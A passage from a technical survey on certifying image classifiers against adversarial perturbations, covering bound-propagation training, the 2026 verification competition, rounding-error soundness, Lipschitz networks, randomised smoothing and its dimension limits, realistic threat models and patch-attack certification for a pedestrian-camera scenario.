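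The small example shows why this can reduce accuracy. Near the given point, the network y = ReLU(2x₂) computes the same values as the earlier one, but intervals are exact for it because nothing cancels. Certified training has to find networks of this kind and rejects accurate networks that rely on cancellation. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, call this problem over-regularisation, meaning that training constrains the network too strongly.

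Training with tighter linear bounds works worse than training with interval bounds, even though tighter bounds should reject fewer robust networks. De Palma attributes this to the optimisation. The interval loss changes smoothly as the weights change, while losses from tighter bounds can jump.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev showed in 2020 that every continuous function can be approximated by a ReLU network for which interval analysis gives limits as close as desired to the function's true range. They also proved in 2021 that for any network classifying just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis can't prove. The two results are compatible because the first concerns a network chosen to suit a particular function, while the second concerns a specification chosen for a given network. Neither result establishes whether training can find a suitable network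 for photographs.

Recent methods no longer insist that the interval loss itself be small. They minimise a mixture, in its simplest form

(1 − c) · (loss on an adversarial example) + c · (loss from interval limits)

with c between 0 and 1. The attack gives a value below the true worst-case loss and the intervals one above it. The mixture may be on either side, so it proves nothing. The proof comes after training, from a branch-and-bound verifier that can cope with some cancellation.

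De Palma trains the certified network to reproduce the values in the last hidden layer of a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already had adversarial training. Melis and colleagues also use such a teacher but match its output probabilities instead, which in their comparison raised certified accuracy by up to 5.4 percentage points over matching hidden layers.

### Certified accuracy on small photographs

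For VNN-COMP 2026, Konstantin Kaulen supplied six networks trained with such a mixture. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 × 64 pixels.

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
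|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Kaulen describes these networks as state of the art. But SortNet, a Lipschitz network that relies on a different kind of certificate, already had a reported result of about 40% at 8/255 in 2022.

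If the CIFAR-10 test images count as fresh draws, the first row implies with 99% confidence that the network's worst-case error at 2/255 is at most about 35%. That limit is high, and ordinary accuracy also falls considerably. A ResNet-18 trained without regard to attacks has an error rate of about 6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 16% for the standard network at 2/255 and 43% at 8/255.

The undecided images make networks harder to compare. At 2/255, the standard network's true worst-case accuracy on the test set is between 66.0% and 72.6%, and the wide network's is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The wide network may be more robust, but the verifier can't show it. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries reached the time limit without an answer, using about 35 days of computing in total.

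### Luck in the choice of random seed

A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training images. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, and stopped each when it reached 99.4% test accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, allowing five minutes per image. At a radius of 0.007, the certified share averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points, compared with 0.057 points for ordinary accuracy. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation of the certified share reached 11.8 points.

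Le and Cao compare these figures with eleven papers on certified robustness that gave no confidence intervals. The largest improvements in those papers ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points, so a lucky seed could conceivably account for some of them.

The experiment doesn't show that it did. The ten networks had ordinary rather than certified training, and the tasks did not include CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet. At the radii tested, the average certified share drops steeply, so small differences between networks produce large differences in the count. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was about 5 to 6 points at five of the six radii. Deciding each of 100 images by a coin toss would give about 5 points, so much of that variation might disappear with a larger test set, but most of the 28.9 points on MNIST would remain.

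A certificate for one network remains valid whatever its seed, but the variation between seeds undermines the claim that one training method is better than another. Le and Cao also object to picking the best seed, because a network chosen on one test set may do worse on another. A developer can avoid that risk by choosing the network on one set of images and certifying it on a fresh set.

### The 2026 competition

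VNN-COMP compares verifiers every year on rented machines of equal cost. A tool earns ten points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown". The organisers scale the results so that the best tool on each test set scores 100. In July 2026, α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points on the main track, where it solved 3,164 of 3,373 queries. According to Le and Cao, it also won every year from 2021 to 2025.

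Its results on the vision tasks were more mixed:

| Test set | Values per input | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

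These counts aren't certified accuracies, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets leave out queries that a simple linear bound could prove. For the transformers, they also leave out images with a known adversarial example.

The traffic-sign networks show that high ordinary accuracy is weak evidence of robustness. Their weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, and two of the three classify over 95% of German test signs correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 robustness queries about them, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36.

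α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some queries let the attacker change only one pixel, and others all 150,528 input values. The number of weights is probably less of an obstacle than the number of units that can switch between active and inactive. If a change is small or confined to a few pixels, most units can't switch, so the verifier has few cases to check separately. The 18 proofs therefore don't show that verifiers can handle networks of this size at the radii used for CIFAR-10.

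Transformers are hard to verify even when they are tiny. Their attention mechanism multiplies computed quantities together and uses exponentials, so verifiers need bounds for more than the ReLU. The two transformers in the competition have about 70,000 weights and classify only around 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other sets. The designers had removed the images with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

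The object-detection task is the closest to the pedestrian camera. Its network is a version of the well-known detector YOLOv2 with a much smaller main part and input images of 52 × 52 pixels. It divides the image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes for each cell. The property holds if, under every permitted change, the network still predicts at least one box with the right object and enough confidence. This would rule out an attack that removes a pedestrian from the output, but it would allow any number of false pedestrian detections elsewhere in the image.

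### Rounding errors and hidden counterexamples

All these proofs assume that the deployed network computes exactly the function in the proof. Most verifiers use a model of the network in exact real-number arithmetic, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every step. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, because the next larger number the format can represent is 100,000,008. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two chips that add the same terms in a different order can compute different scores. The verifier's own calculations are also subject to rounding error.

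Floating-point errors have led verification tools to give wrong verdicts. Le and Cao cite a method by Jia and Rinard for finding counterexamples to false robustness claims. They also cite a test set that Manino and colleagues designed to target floating-point errors, and 3% of the tools' verdicts on this set were wrong.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a constraint by a tiny amount. This enlarged the set of permitted inputs, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If it meets the output condition only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise,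 since a borderline case may still give a different result on another machine.

A stricter remedy is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, then widen both by the largest rounding error the deployed network can make. PyRAT, which came third, is sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

Verifiers can also contain programming mistakes. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but a false proof can be detected only if someone knows that a counterexample exists. SoundnessBench supplies queries with planted counterexamples that are hard to find by following the gradient. On its 60 queries in 2026, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, its only error on the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues,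 2025) lists NeuralSAT in second place, but in 2026 NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers and dropped to fourth overall.

Vibecheck scored highest on SoundnessBench, with 53 correct answers and no errors. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly running Claude Opus 4.8, and it came second overall with no wrong answers on the main track. However, the evidence that any of these tools is sound still comes largely from testing. A tool could instead output a proof that lists every case with the linear bounds that settle it, and a small, separate program could check that proof. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

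### The distance to deployed systems

Detectors used in practice are much larger than most of the networks in the competition. The original YOLOv2 normally takes images of 416 × 416 pixels, 64 times as many pixels as the cut-down version takes. The pedestrian camera's frames have over 100 times as many values as the images in the competition's detection task and six times as many as those in its VGG-16 task. The largest version of the vision transformer DINOv2 has 1.1 billion weights, roughly 15,000 times as many as the transformers that the verifiers struggled with. Detectors also produce complex outputs, and the National Academies found no general way to express uncertainty for outputs of this kind.

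Faster verifiers alone probably won't close this gap, because the number of cases can double with each additional uncertain unit. The missing theorem would have to show that, on data satisfying a condition developers can check, a training method returns a network nearly as accurate on unaltered images as one trained in the ordinary way. It would also have to show that a polynomial-time algorithm can prove this network's answer correct throughout the ball for at least 90% of fresh frames. The NP-completeness result doesn't rule out such a theorem, because it applies to ReLU networks in general and the method could return only networks that are easy to verify. For the pedestrian camera, the theorem would have to cover frames with 921,600 values and a property that forbids phantom boxes as well as missed people. The algorithm's proofs would also have to hold for the rounded arithmetic of the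 car's chip, for every order of operations the chip may use, and a checker that is itself proved correct would have to confirm them.

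## Certificates from smoothness: Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing

Verifiers run out of time because they have to work through many combinations of active and inactive units. They can skip this work if the network's scores provably change slowly as the image changes, because a small change to the image then can't close a large gap between scores.

### From a margin to a radius

A function f has Lipschitz constant K if, for every pair of inputs,

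‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

Here f(x) is the list of scores for all labels, and both distances are root-sum-square (ℓ2) distances. Suppose the score of the correct label exceeds the runner-up's by a margin m. If an attacker changes the image by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most K · r. The gap closes fastest if the leading score falls and the runner-up rises by the same amount, K · r/√2 each. The label therefore stays the same for every change with

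r < m / (√2 · K)

With K = 1 and a margin of 0.2, this radius is 0.141, or about 36/255. Computing it takes one run of the network, and the result is deterministic.

A good value for K is hard to find. The product of the layers' individual constants is a valid K for the whole network, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. For ten such pairs the product exceeds a million, and the certified radius is less than a millionth of what the true constant would give.

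Orthogonal layers avoid this. An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so any number of them in a row has constant exactly 1. The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is close to this pattern. Its first layer is an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2, so it stretches every length by a factor of √2. The final subtraction also has constant √2, so the product is 2. Interval bounds were too wide for this network, but the product is exact because y = 2x₂ near the given point.

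The non-linear step ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, but it maps all negative values to 0 and so erases differences between inputs. In a deep network whose layers can't amplify the differences that remain, this tends to leave small margins. Designers therefore prefer non-linear steps that preserve more of the differences, such as the absolute value.

### LipNeXt

Lipschitz networks used to be small, mostly with at most 32 million weights. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled them to two billion. Their network keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for each position in the image, and passes it through a series of identical blocks. Each block does the following:

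1. It adds a learned number to each position, so that later steps can tell positions apart.
2. It mixes the channels at each position with an orthogonal matrix.
3. It shifts some of the channels by one position up, down, left or right, wrapping around at the edges.
4. It undoes the first mixing, applies a second orthogonal matrix and adds a constant to each channel.
5. It replaces some of the values, by default three quarters, with their absolute values.

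No step can increase the distance between two inputs, so K = 1 for the whole network. The shifts replace the usual image filters, which compute weighted sums over neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues proved that, with wrap-around edges, a filter acting on one channel preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter is a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

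An ordinary training step would make the matrices no longer orthogonal, so LipNeXt multiplies each one by a small rotation, which it approximates with the first few terms of a series. Once per pass through the data, it replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error. The stored matrices still contain rounding errors, so a strict certificate also needs a limit on how much they can stretch a vector.

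On ImageNet, the two-billion-weight LipNeXt model has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255 and an accuracy of 57.0% on unaltered images. At radius 1, certified accuracy is 22.4% and accuracy on unaltered images is 41.0%. These results come from two separately trained networks, so no single network achieves both. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison reached 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1. The lead at 36/255 is small because BRONet, with 86 million weights, had already reached 40.7% using artificial training images, which LipNeXt did not use here.

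Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion weights raised certified accuracy by 0.9 percentage points at the smaller radius and 1.3 at the larger. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, each doubling in size from wider layers added between 1.6 and 2 points, while going from 64 to 128 blocks added nothing. Larger models therefore still do better, but at this rate certifying most images at radius 1 would take many doublings.

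### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into one that changes slowly. Lecuyer and colleagues introduced it as a defence with a proof, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact radius for Gaussian noise. Take a base classifier f, add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and ask which label f gives most often:

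g(x) = the label c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is the noise

Suppose f gives the top label A with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier g answers A for every image within ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.5 · 2.33 = 1.16. If p_A is 0.6 and p_B is 0.4, the radius drops to 0.13.

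The proof for two labels goes as follows:

1. Fix a change v of length r. The noisy copies of the altered image follow the same bell-shaped cloud as before, now centred on x + v.
2. Among all classifiers that answer A with probability p_A around x, look for the one that answers A least often around x + v.
3. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result on statistical tests, identifies it. To tell two distributions apart as well as possible, compare how probable each makes the observation. For two equal Gaussian clouds, this comparison depends only on the position along v. The worst classifier therefore answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v.
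4. To have probability p_A around x, this boundary must lie a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The altered image keeps a majority for A as long as r is smaller than that distance.

The proof holds for any f, regardless of size or architecture. These probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same probabilities and its answer changes just beyond R.

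### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then classify 100,000 fresh copies and compute a lower limit on p_A with the binomial method used for held-out tests. They set p_B to one minus that limit. The chance of a false certificate depends only on the noise draws, so it is at most 0.1% per image whatever the attacker does. In the worked case, a lower limit of 0.99 allows at most about 900 of the 100,000 copies to get any other label.

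Certifying a large radius takes an enormous number of samples, for the same reason that bounding the probability of a rare failure does. If the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the certified radius is only 3.8σ. Reaching 6σ would take about seven billion copies. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the image harder to recognise.

The certificate applies to the vote over infinitely many noisy copies, but a deployed system can only sample some of them. It abstains if the sampled vote is too close to identify a winner. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, and on 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker inside the certified radius can push the vote close to a tie and cause frequent abstentions. A pedestrian detector would need a safe response to abstention, or a smaller certified radius within which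 class A keeps a clear majority.

### Putting a denoiser in front

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a custom-trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The denoiser and classifier together are the base classifier f in the theorem, so the proof doesn't change.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps. They are trained on images multiplied by √α, with added noise of variance 1 − α, for many values of α. The method picks the α for which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α, and uses the model to estimate the clean image in a single step. Running all the steps gave sharper images but sometimes added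 details from another class. With the 552-million-weight denoiser and a 305-million-weight classifier, neither retrained, certified accuracy rose well above the 2019 figures. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| ℓ2 radius on ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | – | – | 41.2% (57.0%) |
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) | – |
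| 1 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 22.4% (41.0%) |
| 2 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | – |
| 3 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) | – |

The smoothing results come from samples of 500 images in 2019 and 1,000 in 2022, so their margins of error are up to four and three percentage points respectively. Part of the improvement may also be due to data, since the later system's classifier was trained on a larger dataset than ImageNet. At radius 3, where the noise is heavy and the denoiser tends to hallucinate, a 2021 smoothing method without a diffusion model had certified 23.4% of images.

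Denoised images still differ from the photographs the classifier was trained on. Fine-tuning a classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the same mismatch. Better denoising also helps. A deterministic method with 18 steps raised one classifier's ordinary accuracy under the heaviest noise from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy of an image.

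Certification was already slow without a diffusion model, taking 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2019 graphics card. Carlini and colleagues report that their ImageNet system takes 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. One certificate requires 10,000 copies of the image, which would take about four hours at that rate, or about eight minutes if the 1.5 seconds is for a whole batch.

The theorem also applies to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in words, as long as a fixed rule turns each answer into one of a finite set of labels. Without the rule, "a pedestrian" and "someone on foot" would count as votes for different answers. The certificate would cover changes to the image but not to the question. If the model takes one second per answer, processing 10,000 noisy copies of the image takes nearly three hours.

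### The dimension barrier

All these radii are ℓ2 distances. If an attacker may change each of d colour values by up to ε, the ℓ2 distance can reach ε√d, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees only an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is 388, and the radius of 1.16 from the worked case shrinks to about 0.76/255. Colour values stored at 256 levels can't change by less than 1/255, so for such images the ℓ∞ guarantee rules out no attacks. The ℓ2 certificate still covers larger changes to a few pixels, such as altering 100 colour values by 25 levels each, which is an ℓ2 distance of about 1.

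Three papers from 2020 examined whether noise from another distribution could avoid the factor √d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that it can't if every colour value gets independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution. The proof considers a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all colour values. An attacker who raises each value by ε raises the sum by εd, while the independent noise partly cancels and changes the sum by only about σ√d. The attack therefore succeeds once ε is of order σ/√d.

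Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, even one with dependence between pixels. They require a certificate that holds for every base classifier whose top label leads by more than a gap δ. The average squared noise per colour value must then be at least

ε² · d · (1 − δ) / (800 · δ²)

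Yang and colleagues also proved a limit of this kind in 2020.

These theorems establish how the required noise grows, but they don't all exclude useful certificates at today's image sizes. For ε = 8/255 on an ImageNet picture, with two labels and a top-label probability of 0.99, Gaussian smoothing needs σ = 5.2, which is far too much for colour values between 0 and 1. For the family of distributions that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, Kumar's bound gives a minimum of 1.4, which is still very heavy. The formula from Blum and colleagues gives a minimum of only 0.06, which classifiers tolerate easily. The theorems therefore don't rule out noise with a well-chosen dependence between pixels at this size, though nobody has found any that works.

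Images can also tolerate more noise at higher resolution, as Cohen and colleagues observed. If every pixel becomes a block of four identical pixels, averaging each block halves the noise, so the classifier can handle twice the σ. Since √d also doubles, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The barrier gets worse with resolution only if σ stays fixed or recognition depends on the finer detail.

The certified ℓ2 radius need not shrink as the dimension d grows, although *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) concludes that it does. The paper cites a theorem by Wu and colleagues that limits the radius to 5/√d times the radius of a ball containing a certain share of the noise. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ. The ℓ2 radius shrinks only if the total length of the noise is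 held constant, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly exempt the ℓ2 case from their barrier.

The theorems' assumptions suggest several ways around these limits. All three theorems concern certificates based only on how often the base classifier gives each label, so the certificates must hold even for a classifier that depends only on total brightness. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, describes a method called DSRS that also measures these frequencies under a second noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst cases. He presents it as the first refutation of the belief that such black-box certificates are inherently loose. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reduces d by smoothing in a low-dimensional space. This prevents attackers from using directions in which natural images hardly vary, but it also loses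 any useful detail in those directions. Lipschitz networks can avoid the factor √d if their layers have a small Lipschitz constant in the ℓ∞ norm, as in SortNet, but the best-known results for that approach are on small images.

For small images, the barrier often matters little. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255. The best diffusion-denoised classifier has a certified accuracy of 65.5% at that radius and classifies 91.2% of unaltered images correctly. The best bound-propagation result at 2/255, reported in the previous section, was a certified accuracy of 66.0%, with 83.5% accuracy on unaltered images. Smoothing nearly matches that certified accuracy while also covering many other changes, although the smoothed classifier had extra training data and its certificates are probabilistic.

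### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

Hu and colleagues object to smoothing because they consider even a 0.1% rate of false certificates unacceptable where security is critical, and because certifying each image takes thousands of runs of the network.

Lowering the failure probability from one in a thousand to one in a billion, with the same 100,000 copies, reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.5σ, which weakens the first objection. When the failure probability is that low, rounding errors or programming mistakes may well be the greater risk, and these also affect deterministic certificates.

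*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari et al., 2024) gives a general procedure for removing the randomness from a robust classifier while preserving its certificates. For smoothing, this could require a lot of computation. Suppose the system draws one set of noise patterns in advance and uses it for every image. By the union bound, about four billion patterns are enough to estimate the vote to within one percentage point on every possible ImageNet image at once. The classifier is then deterministic, but it has to run the network about four billion times for each image.

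The objection about computing time is harder to answer. A developer can compute certified accuracy once, before the car goes on sale, but the car still has to classify many noisy copies of every frame. With 100 copies and no diffusion model, one ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. LipNeXt produces both the prediction and its certified radius in one run of the network.

Smoothing certifies far more images than Lipschitz networks do. At radius 1, LipNeXt certifies a smaller share than even the 2019 smoothing result, which also used only ImageNet for training. The requirement that K = 1 can't fully explain this, because a smoothed classifier meets it too. Cohen and colleagues note a later result showing that σ · Φ⁻¹(p_c), computed from the probability p_c of any one label c, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Scores that meet this limit can therefore certify around 54% of ImageNet images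 at radius 1. LipNeXt's architecture, training method or data evidently don't produce scores that good.

No one has proved that training can find a network that computes such scores in a single run. A theorem showing this would have to name a training method and a condition on the data that a developer can check. It would also have to guarantee that the resulting network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, including rounding errors, and a certified accuracy within a few points of the smoothed classifier's.

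A proof for ℓ∞ changes would have to use a measurable property of the base classifier beyond its label frequencies under one kind of noise, and derive from it a radius of at least 2/255 on the pedestrian camera's 921,600 colour values. Gaussian smoothing would need σ = 3.2 to certify that radius with a top-label probability of 0.99. The new certificate would have to work with noise light enough to leave a pedestrian recognisable, and with few enough noisy copies of each frame to classify them all before the next frame arrives.

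## What the certified attacker can do and what a real one can do

The certificates in the last two sections cover an attacker who can change an image by at most a fixed distance. Someone who wants to fool a real camera is more likely to use a sticker, a projector or an edited file, and none of these has to keep the image within that distance.

### The size of ordinary changes

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 distance of 1 evenly over them changes each by about 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 255, which nobody would notice. Many ordinary changes to an image are much larger, but even at this radius the best smoothed classifier in the previous section certified only about half of ImageNet images.

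| Change to the image | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|
| Sideways shift by one pixel, if neighbouring values typically differ by 13 grey levels | about 20 |
| Sticker of 32 × 32 pixels that changes each value by half its range | about 28 |
| Whole image brighter by 25 grey levels | about 38 |

A sticker, or a one-pixel shift across a sharp edge, can change a single pixel value by nearly its full range, while the ℓ∞ certificates for small photographs cover changes of at most 8/255 per value. A classifier may well withstand these larger changes, but a norm-ball certificate doesn't guarantee that it will.

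### Changes that alter the right answer

Enlarging the ball creates another problem, because a large ball also contains images with a different correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a change within the permitted distance alters the label people would give the image but not the label the model gives it.

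The experiments used MNIST digits, for which robust training reaches large radii. For each digit, an algorithm found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original towards it. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the brightness range, people gave a new label to 37 of 100 digits. They gave a new label to 88% of the 50 digits that one of the researchers edited by hand within the same limit.

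The team then tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at exactly this radius. On the 100 automated images, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63%. On the hand-made images, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% is correct, but it guarantees that the network keeps its original answer even for images that no longer show the original digit.

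Certified accuracy can't reveal this failure, since it is computed as if the test label were correct throughout the ball. MNIST also makes the failure easy to learn, because its digits are centred and tidied up. A crude feature such as the number of bright pixels therefore predicts an 8 fairly well without defining one. Training on shifted and rotated digits brought the networks' answers closer to people's, but networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended one.

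On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, roughly the size of the one-pixel shift in the table. No current ImageNet certificate has a radius close to 19, but removing a small object takes a much smaller change. Suppose a distant pedestrian at night fills 10 × 20 pixels and differs from the road behind them by 5 grey levels. Erasing the pedestrian changes the frame by 5/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.48 in the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around this frame therefore includes the same frame without the pedestrian, so no detector can have a valid certificate of correctness for both frames at that radius.

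Replacing the distance measure with a better one would be hard. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different one. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example per class, a nearest-neighbour rule would classify everything correctly, so constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the recognition problem. A certificate requires only a set of changes that never alter the label, but it is hard to make that set large enough to include the changes attackers make.

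### The case against small perturbations

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most papers on defences dealt with a game unrelated to any specific security problem. Their argument has five premises:

1. A claim about security needs a realistic attacker with a stated goal and stated limits, preferably modelled on attacks against a real system.
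2. Most defence papers instead hand the attacker a random image and permit only a change that is small in some norm.
3. Real attackers seldom face those limits. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture visibly, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers compose their images from scratch. Anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. The team looked for a real system in which the attacker's change had to be undetectable and found none.
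4. Even for such a system, a norm would be a poor measure of what people notice, since a one-pixel shift is subtle to the eye but large in any norm for most images.
5. An attacker may not need to change anything. Submitting ordinary images until one fails also works, and a defence that raises the ordinary error rate makes this easier.

They conclude that, without knowledge of the attacker's limits, greater robustness has no clear relationship to security.

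Today's certified networks are vulnerable to the attack with ordinary images. An attacker who submits random CIFAR-10 photographs needs two or three attempts on average against the standard network certified at 8/255, compared with about 17 against an ordinary ResNet-18.

Experience with deployed software supports the claim about real attackers. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. They found that most relevant attackers can't make small changes to the pixels and have no reason to limit themselves to such changes. Many weaknesses were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, which a certificate for one network does not cover.

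Defenders of the norm ball can reply that passing its test is necessary for security, though not sufficient. If an attacker can edit the image file at will, they can make tiny changes, and a system that fails against those is insecure. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 paper, had earlier helped to introduce norm balls as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, hoping that its solutions would carry over to harder problems. He also disagreed with his colleagues about ordinary errors, arguing that how much of the input space is misclassified matters less than how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it.

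The reply is logically sound as long as the ball is small enough never to change the correct label. But defences designed for the ball have mostly not worked against other attacks. When Gilmer and colleagues let an attacker change the background pixels freely, leaving the digit readable, the accuracy of the best MNIST defence of the time fell to zero. An attacker with no knowledge of the network could also cause an error by drawing a random line across the image, in a median of six attempts. Meeting a minimum requirement can also reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. In one comparison they reproduce, a defended model was worth this loss only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of the inputs. A certificate is therefore more useful if it covers changes that attackers are known to make, such as stickers.

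### Stickers

A patch attack can change one region of the image in any way but leaves the rest unchanged. *PatchCleanser* (2021), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, certifies classifiers against it by covering parts of the image with blank masks. For a patch of width p and masks placed s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, so that some mask completely hides the patch wherever it is. A 32 × 32 image with a 5 × 5 patch needs 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, placed 5 pixels apart.

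The system classifies an image as follows:

1. It classifies the image under each mask separately. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer.
2. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask. If the answer stays the same under all of them, it outputs that answer.
3. If no mask passes this test, it outputs the majority answer.

To certify an unaltered image, the developer checks every pair of masks. If the classifier gives the correct label y each time, no patch can change the system's output. The proof uses the mask M that hides the patch. Under M, the attacked image is identical to the original, so the answer is y whatever second mask the system adds. If all the single masks give the same answer, it must be y. If another mask gives a wrong answer, adding M changes that answer to y, so the wrong answer fails the test in step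 2. The system then outputs y in step 3 if y is the majority answer, and otherwise in step 2, because M itself passes the test.

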